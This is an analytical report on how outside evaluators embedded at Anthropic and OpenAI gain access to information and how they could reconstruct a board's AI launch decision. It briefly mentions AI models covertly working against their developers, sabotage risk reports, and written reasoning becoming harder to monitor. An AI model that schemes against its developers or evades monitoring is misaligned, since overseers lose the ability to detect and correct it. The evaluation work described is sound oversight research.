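The outsiders in these programmes are embedded evaluators, whose rights come from their agreements with the company. If the company refuses them a document, they can usually do little but report the refusal. An embedded inspector could demand the document by law, but no government appears to have stationed one at an AI developer. In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessment.

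Other industries have had inspectors on site for decades. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking and meat production among them in a paper for the research organisation GovAI on how embedded evaluation could work. The US rule they cite for nuclear plants gives resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees. Anthropic has compared its own arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair as far as daily presence goes, but Anthropic chose its evaluator, which a bank can't do.

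Governments can also obtain records by suing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators. Discovery could give the state's lawyers emails and minutes that no evaluator will see, though probably long after the decisions they describe.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's first evaluator with broad access is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot access customer data, privileged information or the internal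 design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share other information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR's terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Other evaluators get weaker terms. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

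METR's "employee-like" access could show it a lot about how a launch decision was made, because risk assessment staff presumably see test results, drafts of risk reports and the arguments over them. But most employees never see board minutes, so this access may not include them. That matters less when executives make the decision, because the drafts and comments are closer to it than anything in the board's files.

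The exclusion of privileged material is more serious, because METR cannot read what counsel said about a launch. Anthropic has a sound legal reason to withhold that advice as long as most US courts reject selective waiver.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations. The table draws on ITPro, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

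| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months inside OpenAI; staff contacts selected by OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; scope narrower than METR had proposed |
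| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate; in 2027, how it uses the results to decide on a release | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Transluce's planned 2027 study is directly about launch decisions. It could cover the step between a report of two unfinished tests and an approval. But if Transluce has access only to documents and people OpenAI has approved, it may miss the strongest objections.

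UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

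Even an honest selection of interviewees can miss the people who objected. Suppose 20 people worked on a release, three of them wanted to delay it, and the company approves five for interview. If it picks the five at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that it picks none of the three. With ten interviews the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If the company avoids known objectors, more interviews won't reach them until it runs out of other people. The right to suggest names is useful only if the evaluator already knows whom to ask for, perhaps from a comment on a draft.

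*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she objected to a launch at a meeting whose minutes contain no objection. Without independent evidence of what she said, Apollo could publish her account only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, readers might learn that it had declined to confirm something, but not what. The rule therefore makes interviews more useful for finding documents than as evidence.

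OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limits essential to the pilot. This right protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one, though they still have to trust conclusions they cannot check.

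### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

For someone studying a launch, Slack may be the biggest omission. People raise objections there before they write anything formal, and each message has a date and an author. An evaluator could see, for example, that the safety lead opposed the release on Monday and supported it on Thursday, and could read what colleagues told her in between. Without Slack, the evaluator depends on the documents people decided to write and the conversations the company approved.

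Messages have drawbacks as evidence. People joke in them, and an evaluator who joins late can miss the context. There may also be too many to read. The METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. Team member Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. There would be far fewer messages about one launch, but a company could reasonably want to limit a search to certain channels and dates.

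OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

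This is a fair defence of a pilot meant to test whether a model works against its developers, since training data and test results may answer that question better than office messages. It is a weaker defence of Altman's original promise, because ordinary employees do not need approval for each colleague they talk to. It also offers little to someone who wants to know how OpenAI decides on launches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Evaluators will find those norms hard to assess if they cannot watch staff apply them.

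### Three dismissals

Interviews are much less useful if staff think talking to an evaluator could get them fired. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni also worked on it.

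A later Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what led to the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

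The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, and that she had earlier asked it to remove that access. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the company had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They also said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders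 cannot tell which account is right.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are in a dispute with the company, and the fear they describe is hard to measure from outside. Still, employees will be careful if they believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, or if they believe he broke a rule but don't know which. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help in either case.

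The three sent a letter to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others, asking the company to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators. If the committee's minutes contain only "the Committee noted the letter", an evaluator who wanted to know how it responded would have to ask the members whether they discussed it.

### Three channels of information

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's sources into infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems, training environments and internal models. Personnel includes meetings, messaging channels, interviews, questionnaires and demonstrations. Documentation includes test results, incident reports and logs of what AI agents did.

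They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers who study whether models follow their developers' intentions. A developer that refuses a further request should give the evaluator a specific reason. The developer could redact sensitive information before publication, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

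The last recommendation could also lead to better minutes. If an evaluator escalates a concern in writing, there is a record of what she wrote, and she can compare it with the minutes of the meeting that discussed it.

Charnock and colleagues also advise developers and evaluators to agree in advance how to handle legally compelled disclosure. For example, if a developer gives an evaluator a copy of its committee's minutes, a plaintiff may ask a court to order the evaluator to produce them. That risk would give the developer's lawyers a reason to refuse access, or to write future minutes on the assumption that the evaluator's copy could be disclosed.

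One partial solution is to let the evaluator read the minutes in the office without keeping a copy. Another is to let her attend the meeting, so that she depends less on the minutes. In either case, a court could still order her to hand over her notes or testify.

### Checking one launch decision

Suppose an evaluator has wider access than OpenAI gives its assessors and wants to know how the invented AI developer's board weighed the two unfinished tests on Model M. She could begin with a timeline from the test logs and the release schedule, which staff kept for their own use. She can use the logs to prove that both tests were still running when the model was released, and the schedule to prove whether the date moved, but neither can show what anyone thought about it.

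She then collects every version of the risk paper, with its comments and tracked changes, and puts the relevant sentences next to each other:

| Document | What it contains about the tests |
|---|---|
| Safety lead's first draft, 2 March | "Two of nine tests are unfinished. We recommend waiting for the results." |
| Third draft, after comments from the product team, 6 March | "Two of nine tests are unfinished. We expect results within two weeks." |
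| Board pack, 9 March | "Testing is substantially complete." |
| Minutes of the 16 March meeting, approved 20 April | "The Board discussed the status of testing." |

The recommendation to wait was gone by the third draft, and the number of unfinished tests by the time the paper reached the directors. The comments may identify who asked for each change, but they do not prove that anyone meant to mislead the board. The safety lead may have changed her mind after seeing encouraging early results, or somebody may have cut the paper to fit on two pages. An evaluator would often be wrong to treat a deletion as a cover-up, but she can use the deletions to ask precise questions.

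Comparing two versions of a document has already been useful at Anthropic. In 2025 the company gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also compared private and public wording in its review of a report from August 2026, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the difference. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

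Brinsa treats this gap as the main story, which seems slightly unfair, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was accurate, but anyone who read only that sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to two. Similarly, a reader of the Model M board pack could not know that "substantially complete" meant seven tests out of nine.

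The board pack is the best evidence of what the directors could have known. Many boards receive their papers through software that logs who opened each file, so the evaluator may learn that two directors never opened the pack. Even a director who opened it may not have read it, and somebody may have told the other two about the missing tests at the meeting. The minutes can establish that the board approved the release and when. If they mention the request for a delay, a director probably made it, but if they don't, the evaluator needs to ask whether anyone did.

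An evaluator should interview the participants separately and as soon as possible, and hear their own accounts before showing them any documents. Otherwise they may repeat what they have just read. Nearly everyone will answer yes to "Did the board consider the risks properly?" A better question is "When did you realise that the release would go ahead on the original date?", because people who attended the same meeting may give different answers, and one of them may mention an earlier conversation. If two directors independently remember the same detail that isn't in the minutes, that is stronger evidence than five who remember only what the minutes contain.

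In interviews, the safety lead can explain why she removed her recommendation, and the chief executive can explain how much the rival's launch mattered. But both have reasons to present themselves well. Interviews are least reliable about motives, particularly after everyone knows how the release turned out. They can still reveal honest misunderstandings. During METR's 2025 review, for example, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

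Finally, the evaluator checks whether the objection changed the tests, the date or the conditions of release. For example, the board may have kept the original date but limited Model M to 500 business customers until the last two tests were complete. If the release plan changed the day after the meeting, and the engineer who changed it cited the board's discussion, the objection almost certainly had an effect. If the plan changed the day before, management may have anticipated the objection, and the board's influence could not then appear in its minutes.

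The directors may have taken the objection seriously even if it changed nothing, because someone may have answered it well. A good answer often leaves evidence, such as partial test results that the safety lead emailed to the director who had asked for the delay. If the evaluator finds neither a change nor an answer in the records, and nobody she interviews remembers either, she can reasonably conclude that the objection carried little weight. She should be much less confident if the company chose the people she interviewed.

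### Sitting in on the meeting

The evaluator could avoid much of this reconstruction by attending board meetings, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The Dutch central bank has for more than a decade employed psychologists to examine how bank boards behave, partly by watching them meet, and supervisors from the European Central Bank attend some board meetings as observers. An observer can notice things that minutes rarely contain, such as a chief executive who interrupts every question or a director who starts to object and then gives up.

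OpenAI's published list of resources for its assessors includes documentation and discussions with researchers and engineers, but does not mention meetings where executives or directors decide on a release. If an outsider attended such a meeting, the company would risk losing legal privilege over any advice counsel gave in front of them. The outsider would probably have to leave for that part of the meeting, which might be the most important part when a launch is controversial.

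People also behave differently when someone is watching. US nuclear rules forbid plant staff to announce an inspector's arrival, but a board would notice an extra person at the table. Directors might ask more questions to impress the inspector, or they might ask fewer, as members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee did after learning that others would read their transcripts. A safety lead might soften a warning because a stranger is listening, or find it easier to give one because managers can't later deny hearing it.

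An observer can reduce these effects but not remove them. If she attends every meeting for a year, the directors may get used to her, and keeping up a performance for that long is tiring. She can ask people separately afterwards whether a meeting was typical. She can also check whether boards delay or amend more proposals when she is there than when she is not, although the proposals may differ.

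An observer who attends regularly also learns how to read the minutes of meetings she missed. Suppose she hears 12 objections over ten meetings, and the approved minutes contain three of them. This secretary records about one objection in four, so if the previous year's minutes contain two, the directors probably raised around eight. The estimate is rough because 12 objections is a small sample. The secretary may also have become more thorough once an observer could check the minutes, in which case the true number for the previous year was higher. The estimate is still better than guessing how much the secretary left out.

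### When the discussion moves elsewhere

One objection to giving evaluators more access is that frank discussion will move to where they can't see it. If evaluators attend the board meeting, the chief executive can decide on the launch with two directors over dinner, and if evaluators can read Slack, staff can phone each other instead. Each new form of access then gives evaluators a tidier record of less important conversations, and they may be worse off than before if they believe the record is complete.

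This would probably happen to some extent. Directors already talk between meetings, often for good reasons, and OpenAI's investigators found employees using disappearing messages even without an evaluator reading their chats. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice. That may be true, but no one can check someone's account against messages that have disappeared.

However, a large company cannot make a launch decision entirely in private. Engineers need a date, the safety team needs to know which tests to finish, and somebody has to formally approve the release. A private agreement therefore tends to show up as an unexplained change. For example, the safety lead might oppose the release in one draft and support it in the next, with no new test results, or the board might approve a disputed launch in five minutes. An evaluator who sees this can ask each participant when they learned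 of the decision and from whom. Someone who was part of the private agreement may lie or refuse to answer, but they have to do so without knowing what the others have told the evaluator.

Private discussion also has drawbacks for the company. Fewer people hear the evidence, and those left out may later object more loudly or tell the evaluator. These drawbacks are unlikely to stop a few executives who are determined to hide a disagreement, but they should matter more to the probably much larger group who merely find it awkward to argue in front of a stranger.

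The objection is strongest against an evaluator who only attends meetings, since a board can easily prepare for an observed hour, and weaker against one who can compare drafts, messages and schedules from the weeks before and choose whom to interview. Under the terms reported in November 2026, OpenAI's assessors cannot do all of that. If an executive and the safety lead settled a disagreement on Slack, the assessors would learn of it only if one of the two was on the approved list and willing to mention it.

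## Records designed to capture how a risk was weighed

A company can keep records meant to show how it weighed a risk, either by choice or because a law or an agreement with an evaluator requires it. For example, if a safety lead and an executive each write down their view of a launch before settling their disagreement on Slack, an assessor can learn of the disagreement without relying on either of them to mention it in an interview. Such records avoid some of the faults of minutes, though a company determined to hide a disagreement could probably get around any of them.

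### A decision record finished before the outcome

A decision record covers one decision and states the options, evidence, objections and reasons. It is most useful to an inspector if it also states what would reverse the decision, and if the company finishes it before anyone knows the outcome. Staff can fill in the options and evidence before the meeting. Anyone who still objects at the end of the meeting writes the objection herself, and the decision-makers write their reply and reasons. After that, nobody edits the record, and later information goes into dated additions.

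A form designed to record how a risk was weighed mainly addresses silent omissions and the hindsight that can influence minutes approved weeks later. If the form has a heading for unresolved objections, leaving them out means writing "none", which is a claim that someone can check.

The record below is for the invented launch of Model M. It adds some details that the earlier versions of the example left open.

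| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Model M to all customers on 18 March |
| Options | Release on 18 March; release on 1 April, after the last two tests; release to 500 business customers on 18 March and to everyone else after the tests |
| Evidence | Seven of nine tests complete, all within the company's limits. The other two measure help with hacking and resistance to users who try to get around the safeguards. Both are about half finished |
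| Unresolved objection | Director A, who voted for release: "These are the two tests I care about most. I would still rather wait." |
| Reply | Safety lead: the partial results look like those of the previous model, which passed. Chief executive: a rival launches on 20 March |
| Reasons | The other six directors thought the partial results good enough. Four of them said that the rival's launch also affected their view |
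| Legal advice | Given by counsel; in a separate privileged memo |
| What would reverse the decision | Either test exceeding its limit, or more than 20 confirmed cases in a week of the model helping with an attack. The safety lead may then suspend access without asking the board |
| Finished | 16 March, 5.40 pm |

An inspector could learn from this why the request for a delay failed, which none of the earlier minutes explained. She could also check the reversal conditions against later events without relying on anyone's memory of the meeting. If the hacking test exceeded its limit on 27 March and the model stayed available, the company broke its own condition.

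Some professional advice already covers part of this. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (AICD and Governance Institute of Australia, 2025) recommends that when a director votes against a resolution or abstains, the minutes should give the majority's reasons. This would not cover Director A, who objected but then voted yes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar to reversal conditions for outside audits of AI developers. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. It also proposes that auditors see governance records and assess how a company makes safety decisions. These are proposals, though, and there is little direct evidence on whether decision records improve a board's decisions or make them easier to reconstruct.

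The easiest way to game a decision record is to make the decision first and then fill in the form. Staff can also record a weak objection because it is easy to answer, or write a reversal condition, such as "evidence of catastrophic harm", that nobody will agree has been met. If inspectors only check that every heading has an entry, the entries will become as routine as padded minutes. It helps to let objectors write their own entries and to require that each reversal condition include a number and a named person who can act on it.

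Backdating is easier to prevent. When the company finishes the record, it can send an outside evaluator a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any word is changed. The hash doesn't reveal what the record says. If the company later produces the file, the evaluator can recompute the hash and check that it matches, though a match doesn't prove that the record was true. The evaluator should accept only one hash per decision, because otherwise the company could prepare several versions and later produce the most flattering one.

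The record also has a legal drawback. If the directors of a Delaware company receive it in connection with their vote, shareholders can probably obtain it through a books-and-records demand. Counsel would then have the usual reasons to soften Director A's sentence, and might do so unless she had the right to refuse the change.

### Estimates written before the discussion

A board can also ask for everyone's view before and after discussing a risk. Each director and the safety lead get the same evidence and privately answer the same question, such as "How likely is it that either unfinished test will exceed its limit?", with a sentence or two of reasons. The secretary collects the answers before the discussion begins. Everyone answers again afterwards, and the company keeps both sets.

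Directors' own written estimates preserve disagreement that is lost when minutes attribute discussion to the whole board, as well as doubts that a director never voices once the chief executive has spoken. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia defend attributing discussion to the whole board on the grounds that a board decides collectively. They also point out that directors sometimes argue for a position they do not hold, to test it. That is a good reason not to treat remarks in a meeting as people's real views, but it doesn't apply to an estimate that a director wrote as her own.

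Experiments have found that conferring can make a group's judgements more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), participants answered questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual ones. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) also found that social influence made groups more accurate. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), earlier experiments contradict each other about when discussion helps. Discussion should reliably improve the average if everyone has equal influence. If a few people have most of the influence, the result depends on what the group believed beforehand and whether those people move the average towards the correct answer.

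So directors should probably write down their estimates and then discuss them, instead of voting on the first set. Participants in such experiments answered questions with known answers, and none had to contradict a chief executive. The studies are therefore better evidence about accuracy than about whether directors would write honest estimates.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates why an inspector needs the first set. Suppose the chief executive, one of seven directors, thinks a test has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit. The others' estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. In one version of the discussion, everyone has equal influence and moves halfway towards the group's average. In the other, everyone moves halfway towards the chief executive's estimate.

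| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 1% | 20% | 4.9% |
| After, with equal influence | 2.9% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| After, if all follow the chief executive | 1% | 10.5% | 2.9% |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates halves in both versions, from 19 points to 9.5, although nobody learned anything new about the tests. An inspector with only the later estimates would see a board that mostly agreed. With both sets, she can see that one director thought the danger 20 times as likely as the chief executive did, and can ask what changed the director's mind, which may have been a good argument. In this model, equal influence doesn't make the average more accurate, because everyone moves by the same proportion. The average could become more accurate only if the better-informed directors moved less than the others.

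Another advantage of the question about the tests is that everyone learns the answer within two weeks. The company can then score each estimate by squaring its distance from the result. The result counts as 1 if either test exceeded its limit and 0 if neither did, and lower scores are better. If both tests pass, the 20 per cent estimate scores 0.04 and the 1 per cent estimate scores 0.0001. If either fails, they score 0.64 and 0.98. One launch provides almost no evidence, but scores from 20 launches would be some evidence of whose warnings deserved attention. This method does not work for the worst harms, which are so rare that a director could estimate 0 per cent every time and get excellent scores for years.

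A chief executive can spoil the exercise by phoning the directors the night before, or by putting management's own figure in the board pack so that everyone starts from it. Directors can also give defensive estimates. One might write 20 per cent to protect herself if the launch goes wrong, and another might write 2 per cent because he imagines a plaintiff's lawyer reading it to a jury. Scoring the estimates discourages both a little. Collecting them before management makes its recommendation also helps, although the secretary can't stop people from talking to each other beforehand.

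### Recordings and machine transcripts

AI note-takers, which automatically transcribe and summarize meetings, have made it easy to keep a full record of what a board said. Most lawyers and governance bodies advise companies not to keep one. Cooley GO's *AI note-taking in the boardroom*, from the law firm Cooley, recommends keeping the tools out of board meetings altogether. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) accepts them as an aid to the person drafting the minutes, but says companies should switch them off for sensitive discussions and, unless litigation is contemplated, delete the output once the board approves the minutes. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia think listed and heavily regulated companies may prefer not to use AI to draft minutes at all.

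If a company follows Clifford Chance's advice, an inspector who arrives a year after an uneventful launch will find only the minutes. These could be better if the secretary compared them with the transcript before deleting it, but worse if a machine drafted them. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia warn that a drafting tool may rely too heavily on the board papers, including management's recommendations, and fail to reflect directors' questions and challenge. At the Model M meeting, such a tool might copy "testing is substantially complete" from the board pack and leave out the request for a delay, even if nobody intended to protect management.

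The argument for keeping a recording is strongest for the exchanges that secretaries leave out of the minutes. *Directors, would you record your board meetings?* (Efrat, 2019) reports on Robyn McKenzie's interviews with 11 experienced company secretaries in Australia. McKenzie suggests that most would be reluctant to include in the minutes a contentious exchange between a director and management that didn't lead to a motion. Director A's request was an exchange of that kind. A recording could probably also have settled the dispute over what Commonwealth Bank's directors said in October 2016. Doug Raymond, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, wants minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like", whereas an inspector would value a recording because nobody has chosen its emphasis.

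The main argument against recordings is that they change the meeting. Steven Cole, a company chair whom Efrat interviewed, said that in his experience verbatim records inhibit frank discussion and encourage people with nothing to add to speak so that they look engaged. Philip-Katyal (2026), in *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes*, similarly suggests that recordings can deter directors who might otherwise challenge management's assumptions. These are practitioners' opinions, but they fit what happened at the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee after 1993, when members asked fewer questions. Automatic transcripts also contain mistakes, particularly when people interrupt each other or use technical terms, and an error can be hard to spot years later.

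Recordings can capture remarks that a secretary would leave out of the minutes, which makes them dangerous for companies and valuable to outsiders. *Before You Hit “Record”* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes a New Jersey sex discrimination lawsuit brought by an employee whom an engineering company dismissed in a video meeting. Her managers kept talking after she had left. She says that an AI note-taker was still running and emailed her the transcript, in which one manager hoped to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". Her allegations are unproven.

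Companies also worry about losing privilege over legal advice given in a recorded meeting. The ruling that worries them most is *United States v. Heppner*, by a federal judge in New York, Rakoff (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used the public version of Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff held that privilege did not cover the reports. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his inputs and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers had also not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff added that if they had, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent.

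None of this was about a board meeting. Cahill (2026), a law firm's memorandum from June, says that courts have not yet squarely decided whether an AI note-taker destroys privilege. It also describes two rulings more favorable to people who used AI tools, in which courts in Michigan and Colorado applied work-product protection to material that people without lawyers had prepared with AI for their own lawsuits. The Colorado court said that using such a tool does not automatically forfeit the protection. A company that pays for a confidential tool and bars the supplier from training on its data is in a stronger position than Heppner was. An AI developer could go further and transcribe its meetings with its own model on its own computers, so no outsider would receive anything. It would still be sensible to stop recording while counsel gives advice.

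That precaution is also the easiest way to game a recording, since the chair can call any awkward subject sensitive and switch the machine off. A log of when the recording stopped, who stopped it and why would at least show if, for example, 20 minutes of a 50-minute discussion were missing. Directors who know they are being recorded can also tailor what they say to the recording, or settle the matter before the meeting.

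A company could reduce the effect on candour by sealing the recordings. An outside custodian would hold them in encrypted form, release them only after a serious incident or at an inspector's request, and destroy them after a few years. Directors would have less to fear than from a transcript that any colleague could open. But the custodian could not promise to keep the recordings from a court, because only legislation could override discovery, not a private agreement.

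### Legal protection for candid records

US law already gives strong protection to recordings of pilots. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, someone suing over a crash normally cannot use discovery to obtain the cockpit voice recording, or any part of the transcript that the National Transportation Safety Board has not published. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the recording in private, but only if that person could not get a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit its use to that case, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. Another provision, *49 USC 1114*, restricts what the Board itself may make public.

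The Board's investigators can still listen to the whole recording and refer to it in their safety recommendations. Plaintiffs cannot use the Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. The law therefore separates finding out why a plane crashed from deciding who should pay, and gives investigators much fuller access to the recording than it gives litigants.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 set up a voluntary system in which U.S. hospitals report and analyse medical errors with the help of outside patient safety organisations. The Act makes these reports and analyses, which it calls patient safety work product, privileged and confidential. Section 299b–22 of title 42 of the U.S. Code allows disclosure in a criminal case, but only after a judge has privately confirmed that the material contains evidence of a crime and is not reasonably available elsewhere.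 The privilege doesn't cover medical records or information that exists separately from the reporting system. An injured patient can therefore still get her chart and question the surgeon, but she can't get the hospital's later analysis of what the surgeon did wrong.

The two laws leave investigators with very different evidence. A cockpit recorder runs even if the crew has something to hide, but a hospital must decide to write its analysis, so there may be none to inspect. An AI developer's decision records would be more like the hospital's analysis, unless a law required them for every launch.

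The protection for hospitals has also proved uncertain in court. MedCity News describes a Pennsylvania case in which a hospital tried to withhold an event report, an analysis of the error's causes and the minutes of its patient safety committee, among other papers. A three-judge panel rejected its claims, which relied partly on the federal Act and partly on a state law protecting peer review. In *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, the Pennsylvania lawyers Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024) argue that courts and litigants misunderstand the Act. Their title is fair, because a nurse deciding how frankly to describe a mistake can't wait to find out how a court will rule. But courts also have to stop hospitals from protecting ordinary paperwork by sending it through the reporting system, as some companies tried to protect security audits by putting lawyers in charge of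 them.

It is much less clear whether such protection leads to better reporting. The US health department's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality* says the Act will improve patient safety by letting providers report errors without fear of more liability. That is the law's purpose, but good measurements of its effect are hard to find. Even a rise in reports could mean either that hospitals were making more mistakes or that they were admitting more of them. The lawyers who had fewer reports written about cyberattacks after courts weakened privilege provide some evidence that legal risk matters. But their clients benefit from secrecy, and adding protection might not bring the reports back.

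One objection to protecting candid records is that it also protects negligent companies from the people they injure. Suppose criminals use Model M to break into a small company's systems, and the company sues the developer. If Director A's objection is privileged, the plaintiff may lose its best evidence that the developer knew the danger and went ahead anyway. The usual reply is that the underlying facts would stay available, as they do under legal privilege, so the plaintiff could still use the test logs to prove that two tests were unfinished.

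This reply works better for hospitals than for launches. A hospital usually analyses an error after the patient has been hurt, so the analysis is separate from the conduct that hurt her. A launch decision comes before the harm, and how the company weighed the risk is part of the conduct the plaintiff complains about. Director A's warning is an opinion about the tests, but it is also evidence of what the board knew. A privilege copied from the hospital law could therefore cover too much.

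A narrower law might protect only the estimates written before the meeting and any sealed recording, leaving the decision record, the minutes and the test results open to plaintiffs. As with cockpit recordings, a judge could review the protected material in private and release it if a fair trial required it. Congress has already protected papers that banks give to their supervisors, so a law for AI developers would have some precedent. But companies would move their most damaging discussions into the protected records, and the decision record would become blander.

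One way to limit this is to make the protection conditional. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith auditors of AI developers, who would lose this protection if they did not follow established practice. Congress could similarly let a developer keep the privilege over its sealed recordings only if it had given the inspector all of them, along with the log of when someone switched the recorder off.
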